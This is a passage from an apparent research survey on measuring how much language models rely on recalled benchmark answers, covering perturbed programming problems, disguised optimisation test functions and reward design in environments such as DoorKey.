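If success fell by 15 points in the published environment and 5 in the new one, about 10 points would be due to recall. This estimate would hold only if the two environments were similar in difficulty and the new one was not in the models' training data.

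Researchers can also change the task so that a remembered answer is wrong. *When Names Disappear* (2025) did this with programming problems, giving models new inputs and counting how often they produced the output for the old ones. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick showed the strongest signs of such recall. In DoorKey, researchers could change the action numbers or make a different object open the door, then check whether the reward program still follows the original rules.

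Recall could also affect the search for good weights. *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (2026) had three models optimise standard mathematical test functions in both usual and disguised forms. When a model recognised an undisguised function, its distance from the best possible value tended to fall by several orders of magnitude. Improvement was slower when the function was disguised.

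Nobody seems to have used a custom environment for a controlled test of recall in reward design. *ERFSL* (2026) searched for reward weights in a custom environment and compared its method with a variant of Eureka over five repetitions. The variant changed the weights in small, random steps and needed many more rounds. The comparison had no matching published environment, so it can't show how much language models rely on recall when they write rewards for familiar benchmarks.
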